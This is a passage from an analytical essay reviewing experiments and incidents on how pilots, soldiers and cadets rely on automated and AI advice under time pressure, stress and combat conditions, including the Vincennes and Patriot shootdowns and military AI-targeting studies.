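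More reliance therefore does not always lead to more error. With an excellent assistant, a deadline might keep pilots from second-guessing good advice and rejecting it. But the same deadline would also make them less likely to reject bad advice if an enemy had fed the assistant false information.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) gave people five minutes to match missiles to missions in a strike-planning task. Participants could plan by hand or call on software that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. This doubled the odds that participants would use the software more (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but their scores did not change significantly.

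The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 16 participants, mostly from a university. Afterwards, several said they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others said they had refused to use an algorithm they did not know. The best score under pressure came from a participant who thought the software's plan was good enough, called it up and then improved one pair of assignments by hand. These results favour deciding in advance how to use the software, since people who had done so didn't have to work it out with 90 seconds left.

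A medical study most clearly separates the effect of time pressure on reliance from its effect on error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. These larger errors may not have a counterpart in a decision to shoot, because an estimate can be wrong by degrees, while a pilot either fires or doesn't.

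Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a simulated luggage-screening task, in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, as a case where people relied less on the automated aid when time was short. When the advice came before people inspected the image, having less time worsened performance with or without the aid. When it came afterward, having less time worsened performance only for people without the aid. In either order, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

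That result is a reason to have pilots judge before they see the advice, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that this order slows people down as well as reducing overreliance. It might suit the identification of a distant aircraft, when the pilot has time to commit to a view first, but it would be a poor way to present a warning to turn.

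Better explanations don't solve the problem of time pressure either. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Showing more of the reasoning behind the advice improved accuracy, but it also gave people more to read and did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

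### Stress and lack of sleep

Combat also frightens and exhausts people. Researchers need separate experiments for this stress and for time pressure, because each can occur without the other.

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half performed in front of judges, a standard way to induce stress, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. Everyone then guessed the next number in a sequence, saw an AI partner's answer and could change their own. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but participants had been told that both were right about 90% of the time.

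Stress had no significant overall effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer. Among the 63 men, stress reduced reliance on the better AI only in those who did not know that correct answers earned money. This was one subgroup result among many comparisons, so it deserves little weight. The experiment is evidence against any simple claim that stress makes people obey machines, but its participants were stressed by being judged, which is a much milder threat than a missile.

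People also took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it. If that holds in a cockpit, a tight deadline will prevent more rejections than acceptances, even if the pilot's trust in the machine hasn't increased.

The life-support simulation tested the effects of sleep loss. Thirty-two engineering students worked with an automated aid once by day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Near the end of their second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Students also checked more in general when tired, opening 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day.

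The tired participants apparently knew that they were impaired and took more care. The extra care slowed them at a secondary task and left some with more trouble when they had to work without the aid again. They had no hard deadline, and their checks took about three seconds longer at night (22.7 seconds). A tired pilot on patrol could compensate in the same way, but one with 12 seconds to spare could not do so as easily. The result gives no reason to expect that tiredness makes people safer when they can't slow down.

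Students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had opened only about 62% of the readings they needed, while those who caught the mistake had opened all of them. A pilot who has time for only two of five checks could miss the one reading that would expose a mistake.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The airliner did not answer radio challenges, but it was sending the correct civilian identification code.

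Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry with the first public account. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been at 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside the corridor. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight correctly. Pentagon sources told Time, for *Blaming Men Not Machines*, that sailors had misread the data and passed wrong information to the captain.

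*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. That goes further than the evidence from the inquiry. Somebody can identify an airliner from correct height readings and a civilian code, but these data are not a recommendation to hold fire. A sailor who reads a climb as a descent has misread the data rather than considered the machine's answer and rejected it. It seems more accurate to say that the crew misread the data while expecting an attack, which resembles the phantom memories of the pilots in the fire study. The Pentagon's response fits this explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the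 defence secretary promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays that showed critical information about approaching aircraft.

The Patriot shootdowns are a contrary example. Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

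In the British case, the Patriot system classed a returning Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them and fired. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was not working. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have changed its classification if they had waited for the Tornado's flight path to change. The inquiry also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

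The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded, according to SpaceNews, that the systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification of aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war. A system that wrongly flagged only one flight in 10,000 would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real missiles, so only 69% of its targets would be missiles.

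"Autonomy" has two meanings here, which call for different remedies. The army psychologist John Hawley, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), describes Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes, which differ in how much they leave to the crew. In army usage, however, an "autonomous" battery is one that has lost contact with its headquarters. The British inquiry counted this isolation as a contributory factor because a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Switching to manual operation would not have given an isolated crew anyone to ask. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an army briefing that recommended both operating the systems manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units".

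The Vincennes crew departed from correct data, while the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, so neither trusting the machine nor trusting the crew would have prevented both accidents. Neither crew clearly ran out of time. Fogarty's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Checking the aircraft's altitude again would have taken a few seconds. The Patriot crew had a minute, and the useful check for them was to wait.

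These cases therefore suggest that people who think they are under attack don't use the time they have to verify. They give only weak support to the premise that combat leaves no time to do so. The right check looks obvious in hindsight, but the Vincennes's captain was also directing a gun battle, and the Patriot crew could have been killed while waiting if the missile had been real.

### Patrols, long-range engagements and close combat

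A fighter pilot on a long patrol usually has more time to check advice than an airline crew on approach, so time pressure doesn't prevent the pilot from using airline-style verification. The danger on patrol is inattention. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe military drone missions as often so monotonous that operators become tired, bored and distractible. They cite an experiment in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated mission of just over half an hour. They also report the view that automation makes such lapses more likely however good the display is. Drone operators work on the ground, but a fighter pilot has just as little to do on an uneventful patrol.

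In long-range engagements, the time a pilot has to check an assistant's advice depends on the decision. Target identification can often begin minutes before a shot, and a wrong identification is the most serious mistake, so checking is both possible and most useful there. Choosing when to fire leaves less time, but an error usually wastes a missile rather than killing friendly forces. Advice to turn away from an incoming missile may leave time only to obey or refuse. An assistant that presents all three as a cue with a button would hide these differences from the pilot.

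Close combat most strongly supports the premise that pilots run out of time to check advice. A chance to shoot may last only two or three seconds, no longer than the shortest check in the table, and a startled pilot may need more time than that. But the pilot can often see the other aircraft, and a glance out of the canopy may identify it faster than any instrument. That glance is also independent of the fused display, so errors in the display can't affect what the pilot sees. Pilots have no similarly quick way to check advice about manoeuvres. By the time a pilot has worked out why the assistant recommends a right turn, the reason may no longer apply.

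### Why automatic pull-ups are easier to justify than automatic shots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the most complete example of choosing in advance to rely on a machine. It continuously predicts the path the fighter would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. The pilot can override it, but it doesn't wait for approval because the pilot may be unconscious or looking elsewhere.

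The system also waits until the last moment because fighter pilots fly low deliberately. If it pulled up whenever a hillside looked close, it would interfere with their work until they switched it off. It acts only when a capable pilot would already have pulled up, which leaves the pilot every decision he or she could still make.

The solution works for three reasons. The ground is mapped, so the software can check its conclusion without taking the pilot's time. Pilots want to avoid hitting the ground, which is what the system is designed to do. And an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds of flight.

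Firing a missile differs from obeying a terrain warning in three ways. The software has to infer whose aircraft it has detected, the decision to fire depends on orders and rules that may have changed since take-off, and the pilot cannot undo a hit. Acting on an alert is justified when *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *q* is the chance that the threat is real, *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed threat. If a needless pull-up is a thousandth as bad as a crash, pulling up is justified when the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, firing requires a chance above about 91% that the target is hostile. Waiting also helps less reliably, because a mountain becomes a more certain threat as it gets closer, but an unidentified aircraft may remain unidentified until it fires.

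Automatic missile evasion, which the agents in the Have Remy flights attempted, falls in between. A needless evasive turn loses height, speed and perhaps a good position, but the pilot can usually recover. An air force could reasonably authorise a machine to evade missiles without the pilot's approval while refusing to let it shoot, if it had dealt with the problem of handing a steeply banked aircraft back to a surprised pilot.

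Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that humans should keep the final decision on lethal force, because commanders' goals change, friendly units may be in the way and unforeseen events occur. Their example is THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, in which automation handles most of the work up to choosing an action and a person controls its execution. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, a multinational military centre for air power, treats human involvement as mandatory during testing, training and early fielding, but allows that this requirement could be relaxed later.

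A person can control the trigger without having time to decide whether to fire. A pilot who fires two seconds after a cue has probably done little more than react to it. In that case, whoever trained the pilot to obey such cues made the real decision, and it should get the same scrutiny as any other decision to kill.

Planners can make that earlier decision narrower than "trust the assistant". The army's Patriot briefing suggested designating safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. An air force could allow pilots to fire on an unchecked cue only if a separate source had already identified the target as hostile and if no friendly or civilian aircraft could be nearby. It could also make the permission expire after a set time, or whenever the assistant lost the target and picked it up again, because the new track might belong to a different aircraft.

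## Experiments with military pilots, cadets and soldiers

A rule that lets pilots fire on an unchecked cue in a few situations depends on them checking cues in all the others. Most of the evidence on whether people check comes from airline pilots and students. Military researchers have run fewer experiments, and their methods differ widely. Some tested pilots in real manoeuvring aircraft, some used simulators, and the largest used questionnaires. The questionnaire results appear to contradict the airline results, because soldiers were more reluctant to act on a machine's recommendation than on a person's.

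### Watching an autonomous dogfight from the cockpit

The experiments closest to a fighter pilot with Centaur engaged took place in flight. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot watched it and did a separate mission-management task. The researchers wanted signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight, so they used how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working.

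Recording checks directly improves on the 1993 complacency experiments, which counted only the failures that people caught. But a rate of checking is hard to interpret without a standard to compare it with, because a pilot who hardly glanced at the agent may have been complacent or may have judged correctly that it was flying well. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to decide whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right.

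In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an "attention calibration" system meant to help pilots divide their attention well between the autonomy and their other tasks. The aircraft again flew real combat manoeuvres, so pilots felt the forces of a dogfight, but the agents' control of it was simulated. Pilots supervised the autonomy while doing other combat tasks, with and without the system. Smith and Schnell tracked gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload.

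That is encouraging about workload, but more trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the agent too little before. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on dogfighting software, borrows a definition that makes this exact. Let *P*auto be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, *P*man the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and *P*trust the pilot's own estimate of *P*auto. A pilot over-trusts the agent when

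*P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto

and under-trusts it when

*P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto

Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the pilot 70%. A pilot who estimates the agent's success rate at 60% will take over and do worse. A pilot who estimates it at 95% is also wrong but will correctly leave the agent in control, so the definition doesn't count this as over-trust.

The definition helps decide who should fly, but not how often to check. The pilot who estimates 95% expects one failure in 20 when the true rate is one in five. By the square-root rule for inspections, a pilot who underestimates the failure rate fourfold will check half as often as they should. An attention system could therefore raise trust and free up time for other tasks, yet leave pilots slower to catch a fault. To show that the system calibrates trust, researchers would need to see trust rise with a good agent and fall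 with a bad one. Taylor similarly argues that a calibration system must sometimes tell its user to trust the autonomy less.

Taylor also describes a prototype of such a system, which gave pilots three cues in a head-mounted display during a virtual-reality dogfight: whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction and force of the next manoeuvre. Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to estimate reliably. The manoeuvre warning, which might have helped the X-62A's surprised crew, wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated it.

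The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the cues to a rate that people could follow. Taylor doesn't discuss the drawback that a slowed cue is most likely to be out of date just after the agent has changed its plan, when the pilot most needs it.

### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

Air forces also want fighter pilots to command drones that fly alongside them. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls that the greatest challenge in flight tests of such drones, more than fixing errors at high speed, was the moment when a single keystroke changed the job from flying to something else.

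*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each person commanded four drones on missions against enemy air defences. A mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. A tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against each drone's readings. After each decision, they learned from a report whether they had been right.

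The scores were sound in some missions and misleading in others. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones. When the recommendations were mostly good, participants also followed a larger share of them and identified more of the signals correctly. They therefore adjusted to the quality of the advice within minutes, but they learned the correct answer after every decision, which fighter pilots in combat seldom will.

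Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust for the rest of the mission. Trust stayed low in a mission where the first three recommendations were bad and the last two good, and it stayed high in a mission where the first three were good and the last two bad. If so, people might keep trusting an assistant that starts well even after it makes errors. However, the early recommendations were also the majority in both missions, so people who averaged all five would have produced much the same pattern. The paper's text and its table of the design also differ on which recommendations were wrong in two of the four missions, though the trust scores fit the text.

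An earlier study by the same research group, with civilian search-and-rescue drones, classified people's responses to a recommendation as complying, verifying or rejecting. For the F-16 missions, Scielzo and Lin analysed only compliance. Their analysis therefore treats a pilot who opened every drone's readings before attacking the same as one who attacked at once, although only the second could have made a commission error through not looking. No one flew without recommendations, so the lower accuracy in the bad missions may be partly due to the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

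In the drone-swarm simulation that PsyPost describes, one faulty drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others, although dealing with it raised the pilots' workload. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned that the sample was small. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust.

The result shows good judgment if the drones fail independently. But if all four run the same software and one has misidentified a decoy, the other three may soon make the same error, and a pilot who keeps trusting them is making a mistake. Similarly, if an assistant uses one set of sensor data to identify targets, time shots and suggest turns, a pilot who catches it misidentifying an aircraft has reason to doubt the turn it suggests too.

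### Stated trust and actual use

In the F-16 study, people who gave the drones higher ratings after a mission had followed more of their recommendations, with a correlation of 0.48. This doesn't show that more trusting people comply more, because Scielzo and Lin pooled good and bad missions, and good recommendations would raise both ratings and compliance.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no such link in a study of 17 US Army aviators, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. The aviators did a computer task much like the one in the 1993 experiments, with radio calls as a fourth job. They could hand any of the four jobs to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in half of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the rest.

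The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Their use depended more on how busy they were. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. This fits the complacency research, in which competing work also plays a role.

The sample is too small to rule out a link with trust. Even if 17 people show no correlation between their general willingness to trust machines and their use of automation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.48. Five minutes may also be too short for anyone to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of reliance.

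The aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. If so, they avoided complacency, but an assistant may not free up a pilot's mind as some manufacturers promise, because attention spent on checking isn't available for anything else.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a similar task. One display showed what the automation was doing and why, and the other hid this information. In some sessions the aviators chose when to hand over a job, and in others the system took it over. The fuller display increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. Choosing when to hand over a job helped them rely on the automation more appropriately and spend less time monitoring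 it needlessly. Vogl and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand or in selected phases of flight, rather than all the time.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. After giving a first answer, the cadet received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the source had been through extensive testing or was still undergoing it. The cadet could then keep or change the answer. In some rounds the cadet received no advice, and the first answer stood.

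For comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail for participants to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
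| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with AI advice that the researchers coded as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets made less than half as many commission errors as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but accept that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The public did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets knew more about AI.

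The difference in skill complicates the comparison most. With two possible answers, the public's 52% is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so many of the public's "errors" were probably sensible. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but if hardly any skilled members of the public took part, no adjustment can show how such people would have behaved.

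The figures for algorithm aversion probably don't show that both groups refused good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change when the AI agreed, and these cases appear to have been counted as aversion. The 44.4% is a share of 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The AI was right in about half of these, or 258, and the researchers coded 229 of those as aversion. Since cadets got 77% right in practice, they must have agreed with the AI in many of the 229.

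Even when cadets really did reject the advice, they may not have been making a mistake. The advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, and cadets did much better than that on their own. They didn't know how poor the advice was, but rejecting advice worse than their own judgment isn't algorithm aversion.

The comparison between the AI and the human analyst is more informative. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the analyst's, a difference that could easily be chance. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither group showed more reluctance to take advice from the AI than from the analyst. Cadets did respond to the note about testing, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested source and 4.6% for one still in testing. That is reasonable when the accuracy of the advice is unknown,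 though the well-tested source in the experiment was no more accurate.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, susceptibility to bad advice from a machine varied with knowledge of AI in something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short familiarisation course might therefore leave pilots more susceptible than no course at all, although nobody has tested this with pilots.

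### Israeli soldiers and AI target recommendations

The clearest evidence of algorithm aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes experiments with a replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the design, in which intelligence about a target came from either an AI or human analysts. Participants assessed the intelligence and decided whether to approve a strike.

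*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the information behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

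The large sample and the comparison between sources make this good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a recommendation merely because a machine produced it, but much weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose they approve 80% of the strikes an AI recommends and 85% of those a human analyst recommends. That would be algorithm aversion, but if a third of the strikes in both groups were unjustified, the soldiers would still be approving many bad ones. To count commission errors, the researchers would have needed recommendations that were plainly wrong and information that showed they were wrong.

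For the same reason, it isn't clear that closing the gap was an improvement. Explanations help if they lead people to approve more justified strikes and fewer unjustified ones. If they only make the machine more persuasive, they raise approvals of both. Explanations also take time to read. The soldiers had one decision to make, whereas Vogl and colleagues' aviators had four jobs to do at once, and for them the fuller display made things worse. An explanation could help a planner at a desk but burden a pilot in an engagement.

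Officers who are reluctant to approve each strike can still approve more strikes overall if an AI gives them more targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI that produces 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Even if officers approved the AI's targets at half the rate they approved the team's, they would approve around 90 times as many strikes.

### Why a good plan is not evidence of reliance

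If an AI's advice is much better than a person's, rejecting it could do more harm than following it blindly. The US Air Force's DASH experiments on battle management suggest that AI advice is sometimes much better. In the third experiment, in September 2025, AI tools from six companies and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting warship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The humans took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

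Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained why the gap was so wide. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training, put them under pressure and handed them about 20 pages of new material. The developers of the winning tool had carefully reformatted that material for their software. The figures also compare the best of six tools (97%) with the human plans in general (48%).

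Even if the gap were the same in a real headquarters, it would reveal nothing about how officers use such a tool. Let *r* be the share of the AI's plans that are viable, and *u* the share of viable plans that officers produce by themselves. Let *a* be the chance that they accept a viable AI plan and *b* the chance that they accept a flawed one. If they write their own plan whenever they reject the AI's, the share of viable plans they end up with is

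*r*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*u*] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*u*

With *r* = 0.97 and *u* = 0.48, officers who accept every plan from the tool get 97% viable plans, and those who ignore it get 48%. Officers who reject every flawed plan and half of the good ones get 73%. The same software can therefore produce very different results depending on how officers use it. The experiment measured *r* and *u* but not *a* or *b*.

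When 97% of a tool's plans are viable, perfect checking would raise the share of viable plans only to about 98%, so aversion to the tool does more harm on average than failing to check its plans. With a tool whose plans were viable 60% of the time, perfect checking would raise the share to 79%. But these averages treat all flawed plans as equally bad, and the better tool's few flawed plans could include one that sends aircraft on an undefended approach to the enemy's missiles. Officers who can't produce a viable plan for an unfamiliar problem may also be poor at recognising a flawed one.

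### Why soldiers seem to reject what airline pilots accept

Every airline pilot in Mosier and Skitka's simulator study shut down an engine because of a false fire message, but the Israeli soldiers hesitated over an AI's recommendations. The results conflict partly because the airline study counted how often pilots obeyed a machine that was wrong, while the Israeli study compared obedience to a machine with obedience to people. Nobody tested whether the airline pilots would have trusted a human engineer's report of a fire even more, so both results could hold for the same person.

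The task also differed from monitoring, because the soldiers and cadets only had to judge a recommendation placed in front of them. Complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the laboratory. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, the Army aviators' trials lasted five minutes, and the F-16 missions lasted at most 15, with a report after every decision. These experiments were very unlikely to produce complacency, even in people prone to it. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not detect omission errors. The military results therefore don't count against the airline findings on monitoring.

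Habit may matter just as much. An airline pilot has years of experience in which fire warnings deserved a response, but the participants in the military experiments had just started using the system. People may be reluctant to follow any new adviser, and that reluctance could fade after a few hundred good recommendations. The military data can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the task, because the people making one-off choices were also new to the system. To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same users for months.

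The Israeli experiments provide some evidence that stakes matter, even within a survey. Their scenarios varied the expected collateral damage but kept the same format, and the preference for human intelligence was strongest when the damage was high. The harm in those scenarios came from acting, whereas pilots in the engine-fire study most feared the harm from not acting. Skitka's students also favoured action when waiting seemed dangerous. People may be less averse to machines than to whichever mistake they fear more. A fighter pilot with a cue to fire has reason to fear both mistakes, since firing might bring down an airliner and waiting might get the pilot killed. None of the military experiments varied the danger of waiting.

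The survey format may also explain the soldiers' hesitation, because people don't always do what they say they would. The airline pilots' questionnaire answers about fire messages didn't match what they did in the simulator. Soldiers might likewise hesitate in a survey but approve in an operations room. Evidence from real operations doesn't settle this. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, described operators who had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong.

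Surveys can't be the whole explanation, though. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on a project that recorded what people did in realistic simulations involving lethal force. Its findings suggest that people working with an AI aid may sometimes give its data no weight. Ignoring the aid differs from distrusting it, and a better record or a fuller explanation wouldn't help someone who isn't using the advice.

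In principle, a decisive experiment could have a spoken adviser like Starsage give pilots the same words, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human battle manager. Some pilots would be new to the adviser and others would have used it for months. Late in an ordinary exercise, it would make its first mistake, either a wrong call or silence about a real threat. Comparing pilots' responses under the two labels would measure algorithm aversion, comparing new and experienced users would measure habit, and including both kinds of mistake would separate commission from omission errors.

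Researchers have difficulty finding enough pilots, because each pilot can experience a first failure only once. They need about 39 pilots in each group, or 78 for a single comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group in which 20% miss the failure and one in which 50% do. Scielzo and Lin had 14 pilots, and Ranes and colleagues had 17.
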